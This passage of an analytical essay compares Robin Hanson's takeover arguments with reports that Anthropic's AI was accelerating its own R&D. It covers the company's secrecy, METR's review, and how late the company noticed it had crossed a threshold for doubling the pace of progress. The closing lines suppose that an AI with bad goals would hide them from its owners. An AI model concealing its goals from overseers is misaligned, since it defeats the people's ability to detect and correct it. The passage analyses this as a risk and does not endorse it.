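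Keeping the acceleration inside one company requires secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic's attempt at secrecy is some evidence against Hanson's view that projects rarely keep powerful methods secret for long. But McCandlish's worry makes sense only if rivals could use the information quickly, and in that case a few leaks or departing employees might end the lead.

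Anthropic's documents also bear on Hanson's assumption that owners would notice a dangerous change. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI helps to double the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic admitted to investors that autumn that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

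Hanson was writing about owners who fail to notice that an AI's goals have changed, whereas Anthropic was late to notice a change in speed. Goals may well be harder to measure than speed, because an AI with bad goals has a reason to hide them.
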